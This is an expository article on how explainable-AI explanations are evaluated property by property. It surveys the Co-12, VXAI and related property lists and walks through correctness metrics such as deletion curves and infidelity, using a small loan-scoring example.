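# Evaluating AI Explanations Property by Property

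## Why explanation quality is split into properties

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. A *model* here is a function, usually learned from data by a computer, that takes an input and returns an output, such as a diagnosis from a scan or a credit score from a loan application. People can understand a very small model by reading it, but not a neural network with several billion parameters, so researchers build *explanation methods*. These are procedures that take a model, and usually one particular input to it, and return an *explanation*, which might be a rule, a heatmap over an image, a sentence of English or a list of scores. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of some aspect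 of how a model reasons, functions or behaves, in terms a human can understand.

Papers differ in what they call an "explanation". In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) use the word for the process and call its output the *explanans*. They argue that researchers must agree on such terms before they can compare two methods fairly. Nauta and colleagues more plainly call the procedure the method and its output the explanation. Distinguishing a method from its explanations matters in practice because a method with a good average record can still return a bad explanation for one loan applicant.

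Much of the work on evaluation concerns *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Research at the large machine-learning conferences has lately turned more towards learned concepts and the internal workings of networks, but many people still use attribution. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 70.6% reported using it, across 16 techniques. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines each feature's number as its contribution relative to a *baseline* input. A baseline is included because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause.

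### A loan model with four explanations

A lender scores applications with the formula

f = 3a + 2b + ab

where a is income, b is savings and c is postcode. The lender collects the postcode but the model ignores it. The lender approves a loan at a score of 5 or more. One applicant has the values (1, 1, 1) and so scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is enough. The baseline, the value that replaces a feature when an analyst "removes" it, is 0 for all three features, and the score there is 0. An attribution therefore has six points to explain, and one of them is awkward. The term ab adds a point only when income and savings are both present, so neither feature can claim it alone.

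Zero is a convenient baseline but not always a sensible one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can produce counterintuitive numbers, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In the loan model, 0 is the lender's reference value for each feature, a choice that a real lender would have to justify.

Four explanations of the applicant's score are on offer:

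| Attribution | Income | Savings | Postcode | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Shapley values |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 0 | The drop in score on removing each feature alone |
| R | 6 | 0 | 0 | The whole score credited to income, for brevity |
| S | 0 | 0 | 6 | The whole score credited to postcode, as a loan officer would expect |

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a procedure that adds the features one at a time in a random order and credits each with the average change it makes when added. Income adds 3 if it comes before savings and 4 if it comes after, so it gets 3.5. Savings adds 2 or 3, so it gets 2.5. Postcode never adds anything. Shapley values therefore split the point that depends on order equally between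 income and savings, whereas Q counts it twice, once under each feature.

S credits a feature that is not in the formula, and respected methods do a milder version of the same thing. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, then computed a variant of Shapley values that fills in missing features from the patterns in the data. The variant also gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features. If postcode is correlated with income among a lender's customers, it can get credit in the same way, even when the lender's model doesn't use it.

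It is also not unusual to have several explanations of one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods put the features in the same order. This leaves open which of the four explanations the lender should use.

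### Who does the testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the standard account of how to test AI explanations, sorts evaluation into three levels by how much it involves people.

*Application-grounded* evaluation is at the top, and in it experts do the real task or a part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. For the loan model, loan officers would review actual applications with P or R in front of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

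*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (which researchers call forward simulation), or name the change to the input that would alter the output. These experiments are cheaper and draw on a much larger pool of participants.

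*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formula, such as a count of the features in the explanation, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the formula or the class of model, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

Current taxonomies still follow this scheme, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). In practice, few papers test explanations with users. Among 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, Nauta and colleagues found that one in five tested it with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Among 617 papers from 2023 and 2024, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies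 in 11%, while 56% claimed some test of whether the explanation was true to the model. The second survey used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of only 25. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 11% and 56% is too large to be an artefact of that.

The three levels specify who or what does the testing, but not which quality is tested, so tests at the same level can measure quite different things. For example, two of the human-grounded tasks above both use lay people and a simplified task. In the first, a participant who shares the loan officer's belief about postcodes will probably choose S over P. In the second, the same participant is given S and asked to predict what the model does when only the postcode changes. They will expect the score to fall sharply, but it will stay at 6. The first task therefore rewards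 agreement with belief, while the second penalises it. Tests without people can also differ in what they measure. Counting features favours R over P, but comparing the explanations with the formula does not.

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed two open problems: which formulas suit which applications, and which factors matter in choosing a formula to stand for quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers still treat the levels of evaluation as separate, and optimise a computed score without checking that it helps people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports one such check, in which 200 participants received explanations at varying levels of correctness and then tried to predict an AI's decisions from the explanations alone. The comparison between the two highest levels of correctness was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether raising an already high score improves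 understanding.

### A bad model or a bad method

To save time, a lender might ask an experienced loan officer which explanation looks right instead of evaluating each property. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge, the most common way of checking them. The same share said they did not know how to check explanation quality.

An explanation depends on both a model and a method, and either can be at fault. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out that an explanation that seems unreasonable may mean that the model processes information unreasonably, or that the method has described a reasonable model badly. They add that a method that is not faithful to the model can make a model that runs on unreasonable rules look reasonable.

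The loan officer believes that postcodes predict repayment, so P's zero for postcode looks odd. Either the method missed the postcode's effect or the model ignores postcodes. The first case calls for a new method, and the second may call for a new model. The officer can't tell which it is from the three numbers, and can tell from the formula only because this model is small enough to read.

The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the lender had a second model with the formula 6c, which uses only the postcode and also gives this applicant a 6. If a faulty method returned P for that model, an auditor checking for discrimination by neighbourhood would see income and savings, consider them acceptable, and approve the model.

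Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, arrange the possibilities in a grid by whether the model is right and whether the explanation is right. A heatmap that looks right can come from a sound model and a sound method, or from two faults that happen to cancel. If it looks wrong, either the model or the explanation has failed, but not both, and the viewer can't tell which. Someone who judges by appearance reaches the correct conclusion in one of the four cases. Even that count assumes the viewer knows what a good model would pay attention to. If the loan officer is mistaken about postcodes, S looks right although the model is sound and the explanation is false, a case the grid does not include.

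People are even more tempted to accept an explanation because it looks right when the explanation is an image. Saliency maps are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly drove a classification. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding that these maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any access to the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will readily take it as the reason for the label "bird".

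Computational tests that don't involve people have the same problem. A common test alters the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. But the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated errors caused by altering the data from errors in the model and errors in the attribution method. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) raises the same concern about separating the model's errors from the method's. Sundararajan and colleagues turned instead to axioms, which are requirements that a method must meet whatever the data, such as assigning zero to any feature on which the function does not depend. That axiom rules out S, but it does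 not help decide whether P, Q or R is the better account of income and savings. The health-care survey adds that the axiomatic approach is generally weak because it is hard to define what one should expect of an attribution.

Explanation quality is split into properties mainly to separate different questions. An explanation can be true to the model yet disagree with what an expert believes, or the reverse, and a single verdict of "looks right" hides the difference. Nauta and colleagues call being true to the model correctness and agreeing with expert belief coherence, two of the twelve qualities on their list. Separating them does not guarantee that a clean test exists for either.

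### Properties and metrics

A *property* is a quality of this kind stated in words, and a *metric* is a formula or test that turns it into a number. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that writers often use the two terms as synonyms. They prefer to say "property" even for the formulas, so that nobody confuses a computed score with the measure that ultimately matters, which is how well an explanation helps a person do a task.

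Properties and metrics need separate names because one property can have many metrics. For correctness, Moshkovitz and colleagues mention three families of test. An experimenter can scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes, alter the features that the explanation ranks highest and watch the output, or delete those features and retrain the model. An explanation method may pass one test and fail another. A paper that reports "high correctness" has therefore reported a result on a particular test, and it still needs to argue that this result is evidence of correctness. Papers also use the names of properties inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues note that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity, a word that usually means correctness.

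Once the qualities are separated, which of the four attributions is best depends on the quality in question. Q is exact if each number should be the loss from removing that feature. P is right if the numbers should divide the six points among the features that produced them, with the shared point split evenly. R and S tie for shortest, but of the two only R names a feature that the model uses. S agrees with the loan officer far better than the others do.

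Which of these matters depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because acting on a listed feature should change the outcome. The scientist has time to remove false entries from a long list but does not want to miss a real one. R would meet the applicant's requirements, since income does move the score, but it would still be dangerous to give to the applicant. An applicant who read it and ran savings down to the baseline before the decision would score 3 and lose the loan. An auditor who wants to know only whether the model uses postcodes could safely use P, Q or R, since all three assign zero to the postcode.

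## The main property lists and how far they agree

A lender choosing an explanation for a particular reader needs a list of the properties an explanation can have, and researchers have been writing such lists for more than thirty years. William Swartout and Johanna Moore wrote one in 1993 for expert systems, programs that reason from handwritten rules. They wanted explanations that were faithful to the program's reasoning, understandable and sufficient, and that took little effort to build and little computation to run. Later researchers disagree about whether effort and computation belong on the list.

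Two years later Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle reviewed rule extraction, in which an algorithm turns a trained neural network into if-then rules. They judged the rules by accuracy, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility and consistency. Accuracy applies because the rules can make their own predictions, which an analyst can check against the facts as well as against the network. Dembinsky and colleagues summarise consistency as meaning that repeating the extraction gave equivalent results.

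In 2018 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec separated the properties of explanation methods from those of single explanations. For methods, they considered the form the explanations take, how much access the method needs to the model's internals, how many kinds of model it can handle and how long it takes to compute. For single explanations, they listed nine properties, including fidelity, stability, comprehensibility and novelty (whether the case lies outside the data the model learned from). In 2020 Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed an "explainability fact sheet" that describes one method under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation.

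### The twelve properties of Co-12

Nauta and colleagues published one of the most extensive lists, and many later authors start from it. It is called Co-12 because it has twelve properties whose names all begin with "co". The properties are grouped into content, presentation and user.

Six properties concern the content of an explanation. *Correctness* is how accurately the explanation describes the model, and attribution S fails on it. *Completeness* is how much of the model the explanation covers. Nauta and colleagues divide it into reasoning-completeness, which concerns the model's internal workings, and output-completeness, which is how far the explanation accounts for the model's output. Printing the lender's formula would be fully reasoning-complete. *Consistency* requires identical inputs to get identical explanations, and *continuity* requires similar inputs to get similar explanations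 if the model treats them alike. *Contrastivity* is how well an explanation separates one outcome from another, so that an approval and a refusal get different explanations. *Covariate complexity* concerns the features the explanation uses and how they interact. A loan officer understands "income" but not an internal coordinate of a neural network.

Presentation has three properties. *Compactness* is the explanation's size. *Composition* is its format and organisation. For example, the same three numbers might appear as a table, a chart or a sentence. *Confidence* is whether the explanation includes a probability, either for the model's prediction or for the explanation itself, and whether that probability is accurate.

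The last three properties depend on the user. *Context* is how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs and expertise. Advice to become younger may describe a model correctly, but a loan applicant can't act on it. *Coherence* is how well the explanation agrees with the user's knowledge and beliefs, and S does best on this property. *Controllability* is how well the user can correct the explanation or interact with it.

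Nauta and colleagues don't expect any method to do well on all twelve properties. They advise evaluators to pick several tests that together cover as many properties as possible, and to show the results side by side, for instance on a radar chart.

### Three shorter lists

Dembinsky and colleagues built their framework, VXAI (for "evaluation of XAI"), around metrics that need no human participants. They found 362 papers that each proposed such a metric or a variant of one, more than 400 metrics in all, and sorted them into 41 groups of similar tests. They then labelled each group with the qualities it measures, which they call desiderata. There are seven:

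- *Parsimony*: the explanation is concise.
- *Plausibility*: it fits human expectations.
- *Coverage*: the method can supply an explanation for every case.
- *Fidelity*: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.
- *Continuity*: similar cases get similar explanations.
- *Consistency*: repeated runs give the same explanation.
- *Efficiency*: the method is quick and works on many kinds of model.

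Parsimony and plausibility concern how a person takes in the explanation, and the other five properties are technical. Dembinsky and colleagues also sort each group by the kinds of explanation it suits and by how much the test interferes with the model or its data. Some tests examine only the explanation, while others alter the input, retrain the model or need a specially built dataset.

Subhash and colleagues collected only qualities that someone had expressed as a formula, and found that almost all fell into four families: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. The first three resemble items on the longer lists. Homogeneity is how similar a quality, such as fidelity, is across different groups of people. If a lender's explanations were accurate for men and inaccurate for women, their average fidelity might look acceptable but their homogeneity would be low.

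The fourth list comes from Quantus, a Python package by Anna Hedström and colleagues that has more than 30 built-in metrics, according to *XAI-Units* (2025). Quantus sorts its metrics into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) adopts the same categories for its survey. Faithfulness, robustness and complexity are qualities of an explanation (lower complexity is better), while the other three categories are named for how their tests work. For example, a localisation test checks whether a heatmap falls on the region of the image where a person would expect it.

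The table below lines up the four sets of names. Entries in the same row overlap in meaning but are rarely identical.

| Co-12 | VXAI | Four families | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Fidelity | Fidelity | Faithfulness, randomisation |
| Completeness | Fidelity, coverage | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
| Consistency | Consistency | Robustness | none |
| Continuity | Continuity | Robustness | Robustness |
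| Contrastivity | Plausibility, fidelity | none | Randomisation |
| Covariate complexity | Parsimony | Compactness, in part | none |
| Compactness | Parsimony | Compactness | Complexity |
| Coherence | Plausibility | none | Localisation |
| Context | Plausibility, in part | none | none |
| Composition, confidence, controllability | none | none | none |
| none | Efficiency | none | none |
| none | none | Homogeneity | none |

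The axiomatic category has no row of its own. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that it describes how a test works, and they reassign its metrics to the quality each one measures.

All four lists include some version of the ideas that an explanation should be true to the model, change little when the input barely changes, and be short. Three of the four also include agreement with human expectations. Beyond that, the lists overlap much less, and several of the gaps are deliberate. Nauta and colleagues left out running time because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues put it back under efficiency for practical reasons, but dropped controllability because the only known measurements of it need a user. They also dropped confidence, arguing that a probability is a further piece of explanation and that evaluators should judge it as one.

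Subhash and colleagues overstate the match when they write that their approach unifies the twelve properties into four. Homogeneity has no counterpart among the twelve, and composition and controllability have no obvious place among the four.

### Sorting the literature

These authors all compiled their lists by sorting what other researchers had written, rather than by deriving the qualities from a theory of what an explanation is.

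Nauta and colleagues took their properties from conceptual papers on explanation quality, trying to cover as many of the proposed qualities as possible while merging synonyms and reducing overlap. They then used the list to classify the tests in 361 papers. Subhash and colleagues reviewed five years of papers from two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, then followed citations and searched for key terms. Dembinsky and colleagues compared earlier lists, including Co-12, and kept the qualities that a computer could in principle measure. The literature on metrics is scattered, and their keyword search of three databases found 673 papers, of which only 6 qualified. They found most of the 362 papers in their collection by following references until new papers mainly cited ones they already had.

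In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) used a technique from the social sciences to mark every passage in 29 papers that defined a property, then label each passage by its meaning, regardless of the name used. This gave eight qualities of an explanation, including necessity and sufficiency, which Co-12 does not list separately. It also gave six properties of the model and the method, and other properties that depend on how users perceive the system.

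The lists draw on theory indirectly. Contrastivity draws heavily on the AI researcher Tim Miller's argument that an explanation should say why one event happened rather than another. VXAI divides its desiderata into technical and human-facing ones, following the two-stage account of Palacio and colleagues, in which a method first supplies facts about a model and a person then interprets them.

Sorting a literature is a good way to learn what researchers have cared about and how they have tested it. A list made this way is unlikely to miss a quality that many people have discussed. But the procedure can't show that each quality is worth having, that the qualities are independent, or that no important one is absent. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues observe that there is little evidence on how such properties relate to whether an explanation is appropriate in a real situation. Agreement between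 the lists also counts for less than it seems to, because the later authors had read the earlier lists.

Subhash and colleagues include homogeneity, a fairness-related property, because they consider fairness crucial to explanation quality. It could not appear among Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties because they ruled fairness out of scope before they began. Neither procedure can settle who is right, because the two groups disagree about what explanations are for.

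A list made from papers also reflects what researchers have been working on. Dembinsky and colleagues judged that 25 of the 41 groups in VXAI could apply to feature attribution. For explanations in natural language, they found published uses of only 2, though they thought 15 more could be adapted. This imbalance is a poor guide to which explanations most need testing.

In practice, people pick only some of the properties on a list. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates attributions that show which features make a model uncertain. It takes correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness from Co-12. It leaves out the other eight properties, some because their tests depend on users or on a specific application, and others because it was unclear what they would mean for uncertainty. It also adds a new property, *conveyance*, which is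 whether a deliberate increase in the model's uncertainty shows up in the features' scores. This seems a sensible way to use a list, but it means that two papers can both follow Co-12 and have few properties in common.

### Where the boundaries fall

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that correctness and completeness differ in principle but merge them into fidelity. They argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits a feature or includes a spurious one, and that the two faults are hard to test for separately. Co-12 itself gives the second point some support, since Nauta and colleagues list one common test, which deletes features in order of importance, under correctness, completeness and compactness.

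The case for separating them is clearest in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' comparison with precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed items that belong on the list, and recall is the share of items belonging on the list that are included. The lender's model uses two features. Attribution R names only income, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2. An explanation that named all three features would have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. Attribution R would suit the loan applicant, and the longer explanation would suit the scientist studying proteins. People who build classifiers want both precision and recall but still report them separately, so the badness of both faults is a weak reason to merge the two properties.

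The merger causes another problem when the explanation is a *surrogate*, a simple model such as a decision tree trained to imitate a complicated one. The usual test measures how closely the two models' outputs agree, which many papers call fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues put this test under their fidelity desideratum, for which they list 34 papers. Nauta and colleagues put it under output-completeness and stress that it does not measure correctness, since two models can produce identical outputs in different ways.

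Suppose each of the lender's customers happens to have the same value for postcode as for income. The surrogate 3c + 2b + bc would then match the lender's model on every customer, even though it uses the postcode, which the model ignores. Nauta and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because an auditor who read "fidelity: 100%" would reasonably conclude that the surrogate shows how the model works.

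The two frameworks also disagree about the *data randomisation check*. An experimenter randomly shuffles the labels in a copy of the training data, which record whether each past customer repaid, and trains a second model on that copy. The explanations for the two models should differ, because the models have learned different things. Nauta and colleagues count this as contrastivity, because it tests whether explanations differ when the thing being explained differs. Dembinsky and colleagues count it as fidelity, because an explanation that stays the same cannot be describing what either model learned. Both readings are reasonable. But VXAI has no contrastivity heading, and Dembinsky and colleagues place a related test, which checks that explanations for different outputs differ, under plausibility. VXAI therefore splits Co-12's contrastivity tests between its technical and human-facing qualities.

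*Ground-truth datasets*, which supply an expected explanation for each case, are the largest of the 41 groups, with 119 papers. Dembinsky and colleagues file the group under both plausibility and fidelity because it contains two kinds of dataset. In one kind, people have marked the features they consider relevant. In the other, researchers have generated the data from a known rule and compare the explanation with that rule. For the loan model, S would score well on a dataset of loan officers' opinions about what matters, but badly on a dataset of scores generated from 3a + 2b + ab.

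Nauta and colleagues place agreement with human annotations under coherence and the synthetic test chiefly under correctness, provided the model has learned the intended rule. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that human annotations tend to reflect plausibility. Their double label is accurate for the group as a whole, but readers still have to find out which kind of dataset produced a given result.

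The lists disagree about whether consistency depends only on a model's outputs or also on how the model reaches them. For Nauta and colleagues, consistency includes giving the same explanation for two models that have the same outputs for all inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because models can reach the same output by different reasoning, and they ask only that repeated runs on one model agree. They also count sensitivity to a method's settings as part of consistency, whereas Subhash and colleagues treat it as a kind of robustness.

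### Uneven coverage

Some properties have many more metrics than others. In VXAI, 18 of the 41 groups measure fidelity and another 3 do so partly. Twelve measure plausibility, 6 continuity, 5 parsimony, 2 coverage, 2 consistency and 1 efficiency. These counts overlap because 9 groups serve two desiderata. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that having many metrics doesn't mean a property is well measured. Efficiency can be measured with little more than a clock, while fidelity has many metrics partly because there is no accepted one.

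In the papers from 2014 to 2020 that Nauta and colleagues examined, 58% of those introducing a method (about 180 papers) tested it quantitatively. Of these, 73 measured just one of the twelve properties, most often coherence. If researchers had measured only coherence for the loan model, they would have rated S the best explanation. Only two papers measured confidence, and only two measured controllability.

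The available software limits the choice of properties further. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) examined 17 toolkits containing 86 metrics and matched each metric to the Co-12 properties. Quantus covered the most, with six of the 12: correctness, completeness, continuity, contrastivity, compactness and coherence. These six differ from Quantus's own six categories. Eight toolkits covered only one property. No toolkit had a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability.

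Some of that gap is reasonable, because Le and colleagues consider confidence, context and controllability better suited to user studies. The toolkits have changed since 2023, but Schiller and colleagues still cited the 6 out of 12 figure in 2026. New metrics widen a toolkit's coverage only if they measure properties it doesn't already cover.

### Many formulas under one name

Two papers that report the same property may have computed different things. Subhash and colleagues list seven named formulas just for robustness to small, general changes in the input. Some use the largest change in the explanation, one uses the average, and others divide the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input. They list further formulas for robustness to malicious alterations, changes to the model and changes to the explanation method's settings. VXAI draws on 75 papers for its group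 of tests that alter an input in the order given by an attribution, and on 51 for its group that measures the size of an explanation.

The same name can also refer to different properties. When Le and colleagues matched metrics to Co-12, they found a metric called "consistency" in three toolkits and classified it under a different property each time: consistency in XAI-Eval, continuity in Quantus and coherence in Shapash. "Sensitivity" is equally ambiguous. Max-Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes, and a low value is good, while target sensitivity measures how much it changes when the output to be explained changes, and a high value is good.

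The same formula can also measure two different properties, depending on what the explanation is compared with. The OpenXAI toolkit has six measures of agreement between two sets of feature scores. Le and colleagues list all six under correctness, for comparisons with a known answer in synthetic data, and again under coherence, for comparisons with the output of another explanation method.

Implementations of a metric can share its name and definition and still give very different scores. *Infidelity* compares the change in output an attribution predicts with the change that actually occurs when someone alters the input. Le and colleagues computed it for one explanation of one handwritten digit and got 1.21 from the original code, 2.36 from InterpretDL, 5,735 from Captum and 24,780 from Quantus. The implementations alter the image in different ways by default. All four ranked the experiment's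 three explanation methods in the same order, so comparisons within one implementation remained useful. Because the scores differ between implementations, Le and colleagues ask researchers to report the toolkit, its version and its settings along with the metric's name.

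## Correctness: whether the explanation is true to the model

Correctness is how truthfully an explanation describes the model. Nauta and colleagues call this descriptive accuracy, to distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how often the model is right. P would describe the lender's formula correctly even if the formula were terrible at predicting who repays loans.

Explanation quality also did not reliably follow model accuracy in experiments by Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), reported in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They scored three attribution methods on 32 datasets, comparing cases that all their models classified correctly with cases that all of them got wrong. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend more on the complexity of the dataset.

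Observing a model on ordinary data cannot establish correctness either. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof that, for any classifier, someone can construct a second one with the same output for every case in the data but arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps. To test correctness, the experimenter therefore has to intervene by altering the input, scrambling or retraining the model, or starting with a model whose reasoning is already known.

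### Removing features one at a time

The simplest test is *single deletion*. The experimenter replaces one feature with its baseline value, records how far the output falls, restores the feature and moves on to the next. If the attribution is correct, its scores should be proportional to the drops.

For the loan applicant, removing income lowers the score from 6 to 2, removing savings instead lowers it to 3, and removing the postcode doesn't change it. The correlation of these drops, (4, 3, 0), with the attributions is about 0.999 for P, 1 for Q, 0.69 for R and −0.97 for S. This is enough to reject S, but the correlations for P and Q differ by less than 0.001, which would be too small to detect in a noisy experiment on a real model. Correlation also ignores scale. Doubling every number in P would leave its correlation at 0.999, even though the attributions would then add up to 12 for a score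 of 6.

Q's perfect result is less impressive than it looks because Q is the list of drops. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the same circularity in language models. Value Zeroing, which scores a word by zeroing it and measuring the effect on the prediction, should in theory get the best possible result on a test that removes words and measures the same effect. The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues has a similar overlap. One of its three methods, Feature Ablation, removes or replaces features individually and records the change in output, and one of its metrics does much the same. Feature Ablation has an advantage whenever the method and the metric use the same replacement value.

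Single deletion also fails when features can substitute for each other. Suppose a different lender approves anyone who has either income or savings. For an applicant with both, removing either one changes nothing, so an explanation that gives both zero would match the drops exactly. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that every new metric come with a form stating its assumptions and known failures. Their worked example, for a deletion test, lists correlated features as a failure because a good explanation gets a bad score when the model can use a feature that remains.

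### Deletion and insertion curves

*Incremental deletion* deals with part of this problem by removing features one after another, from highest score to lowest, without restoring any. The experimenter plots the model's output after each removal. If the explanation is good, the output should fall steeply early on. Experimenters usually summarize the curve by the area under it, and a small area is good. *Insertion* starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

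P ranks income first, savings second and postcode last, so its deletion curve runs 6, 2, 0, 0 and has an area of 5. S ranks the postcode first, and removing it leaves the output unchanged, so S's deletion area is at least 11. On insertion, P's curve runs 0, 3, 6, 6 and has an area of 12, while S's area is at most 6. R gives savings and postcode the same score, so its deletion area is 5 or 7, depending on which the experimenter happens to remove first.

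Q has the same curves as P because the curves use only the order of the features. An attribution of (100, 1, 0) would do equally well. A good result is evidence that the explanation identifies the influential features and ranks them sensibly, but not that any of its numbers is right. A curve's steepness also depends on how heavily the model relies on a few features, so it needs a baseline. Nauta and colleagues recommend plotting the curve for a random ranking next to it.

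Researchers also report the curves in different ways. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* removes 5% of the words or word fragments at each step and records how often the model's answer flips, so a large deletion area is good and a large insertion area is bad, the reverse of the usual convention. Sarpong and Commey note that for text, the drop after removing the top features is called "comprehensiveness". Its counterpart, which keeps only those features, is more about completeness than correctness.

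### Infidelity

Neither the correlation nor the curves check the sizes of the scores. *Infidelity* does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here x is the input, f is the model, Φ is the explanation and I is a random change that the experimenter subtracts from the input. I · Φ is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. E means the average over the possible values of I. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0.

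The loan applicant's values are each exactly 1 above the baseline, so the predicted change is just the sum of the scores of the removed features. If the experimenter removes income, P predicts a fall of 3.5, the score actually falls by 4, and the squared error is 0.25. The average depends on which removals the experimenter includes:

| Attribution | One feature at a time | All seven combinations, equally often | All three features together |
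|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| R | 4.33 | 3.71 | 0 |
| S | 20.33 | 15.71 | 0 |

Q is best in the first column and P in the second. S is perfect in the third because its scores add up to 6, and only the total matters when every feature is removed at once.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Removing one feature at a time makes Q's recipe optimal, and a particular weighting of the combinations makes Shapley values optimal. For very small changes to the input, the best explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. They present this as a strength, since one formula unifies several methods and can generate new ones, but it is a problem for anyone comparing existing methods, because the choice of I can determine which method scores best before the experiment starts. An infidelity score is therefore informative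 only with an argument that the chosen changes are the ones that matter. For images, Yeh and colleagues argue for removing whole squares, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests assume that the model responds sensibly when a feature is missing. The lender's formula does, but a neural network might not. If none of the past customers it learned from had savings without income, its score for such a customer could fall sharply just because the case is unfamiliar.

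Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They started with a standard image classifier that had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information needed, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

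The choice of baseline also affects how methods rank. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion, using 11 baselines that included black pixels, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking changed substantially with the baseline. They also proved that this problem exists even for linear models. For example, a model might score applicants with the formula 3a + 2b, where a is income and b is savings. For an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 2, setting savings to zero changes the score by 4 and setting income to zero changes it by 3, so savings should come first under that baseline. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the score more for income, which has the larger weight, so with noise income should come first. Each baseline therefore favours a different family of methods.

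Insertion gave steadier rankings across baselines, but Picard and colleagues found that this was because the test relies heavily on images unlike the training data. It starts from an image that is entirely baseline, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from these unfamiliar images. The score therefore mostly measures how quickly the inserted pixels make the image resemble the training data, so agreement between baselines is weak evidence of correctness.

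A method can also exploit the weakness deliberately. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises explanations directly for the area under the insertion and deletion curves. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) did this for insertion and found that the optimised scores stayed high even with the internal features that had supported the original prediction disabled. Black images with no content could also induce high confidence. A high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels are enough to drive the output along the tested path, but not that the model relied on the same computation when it classified the original image.

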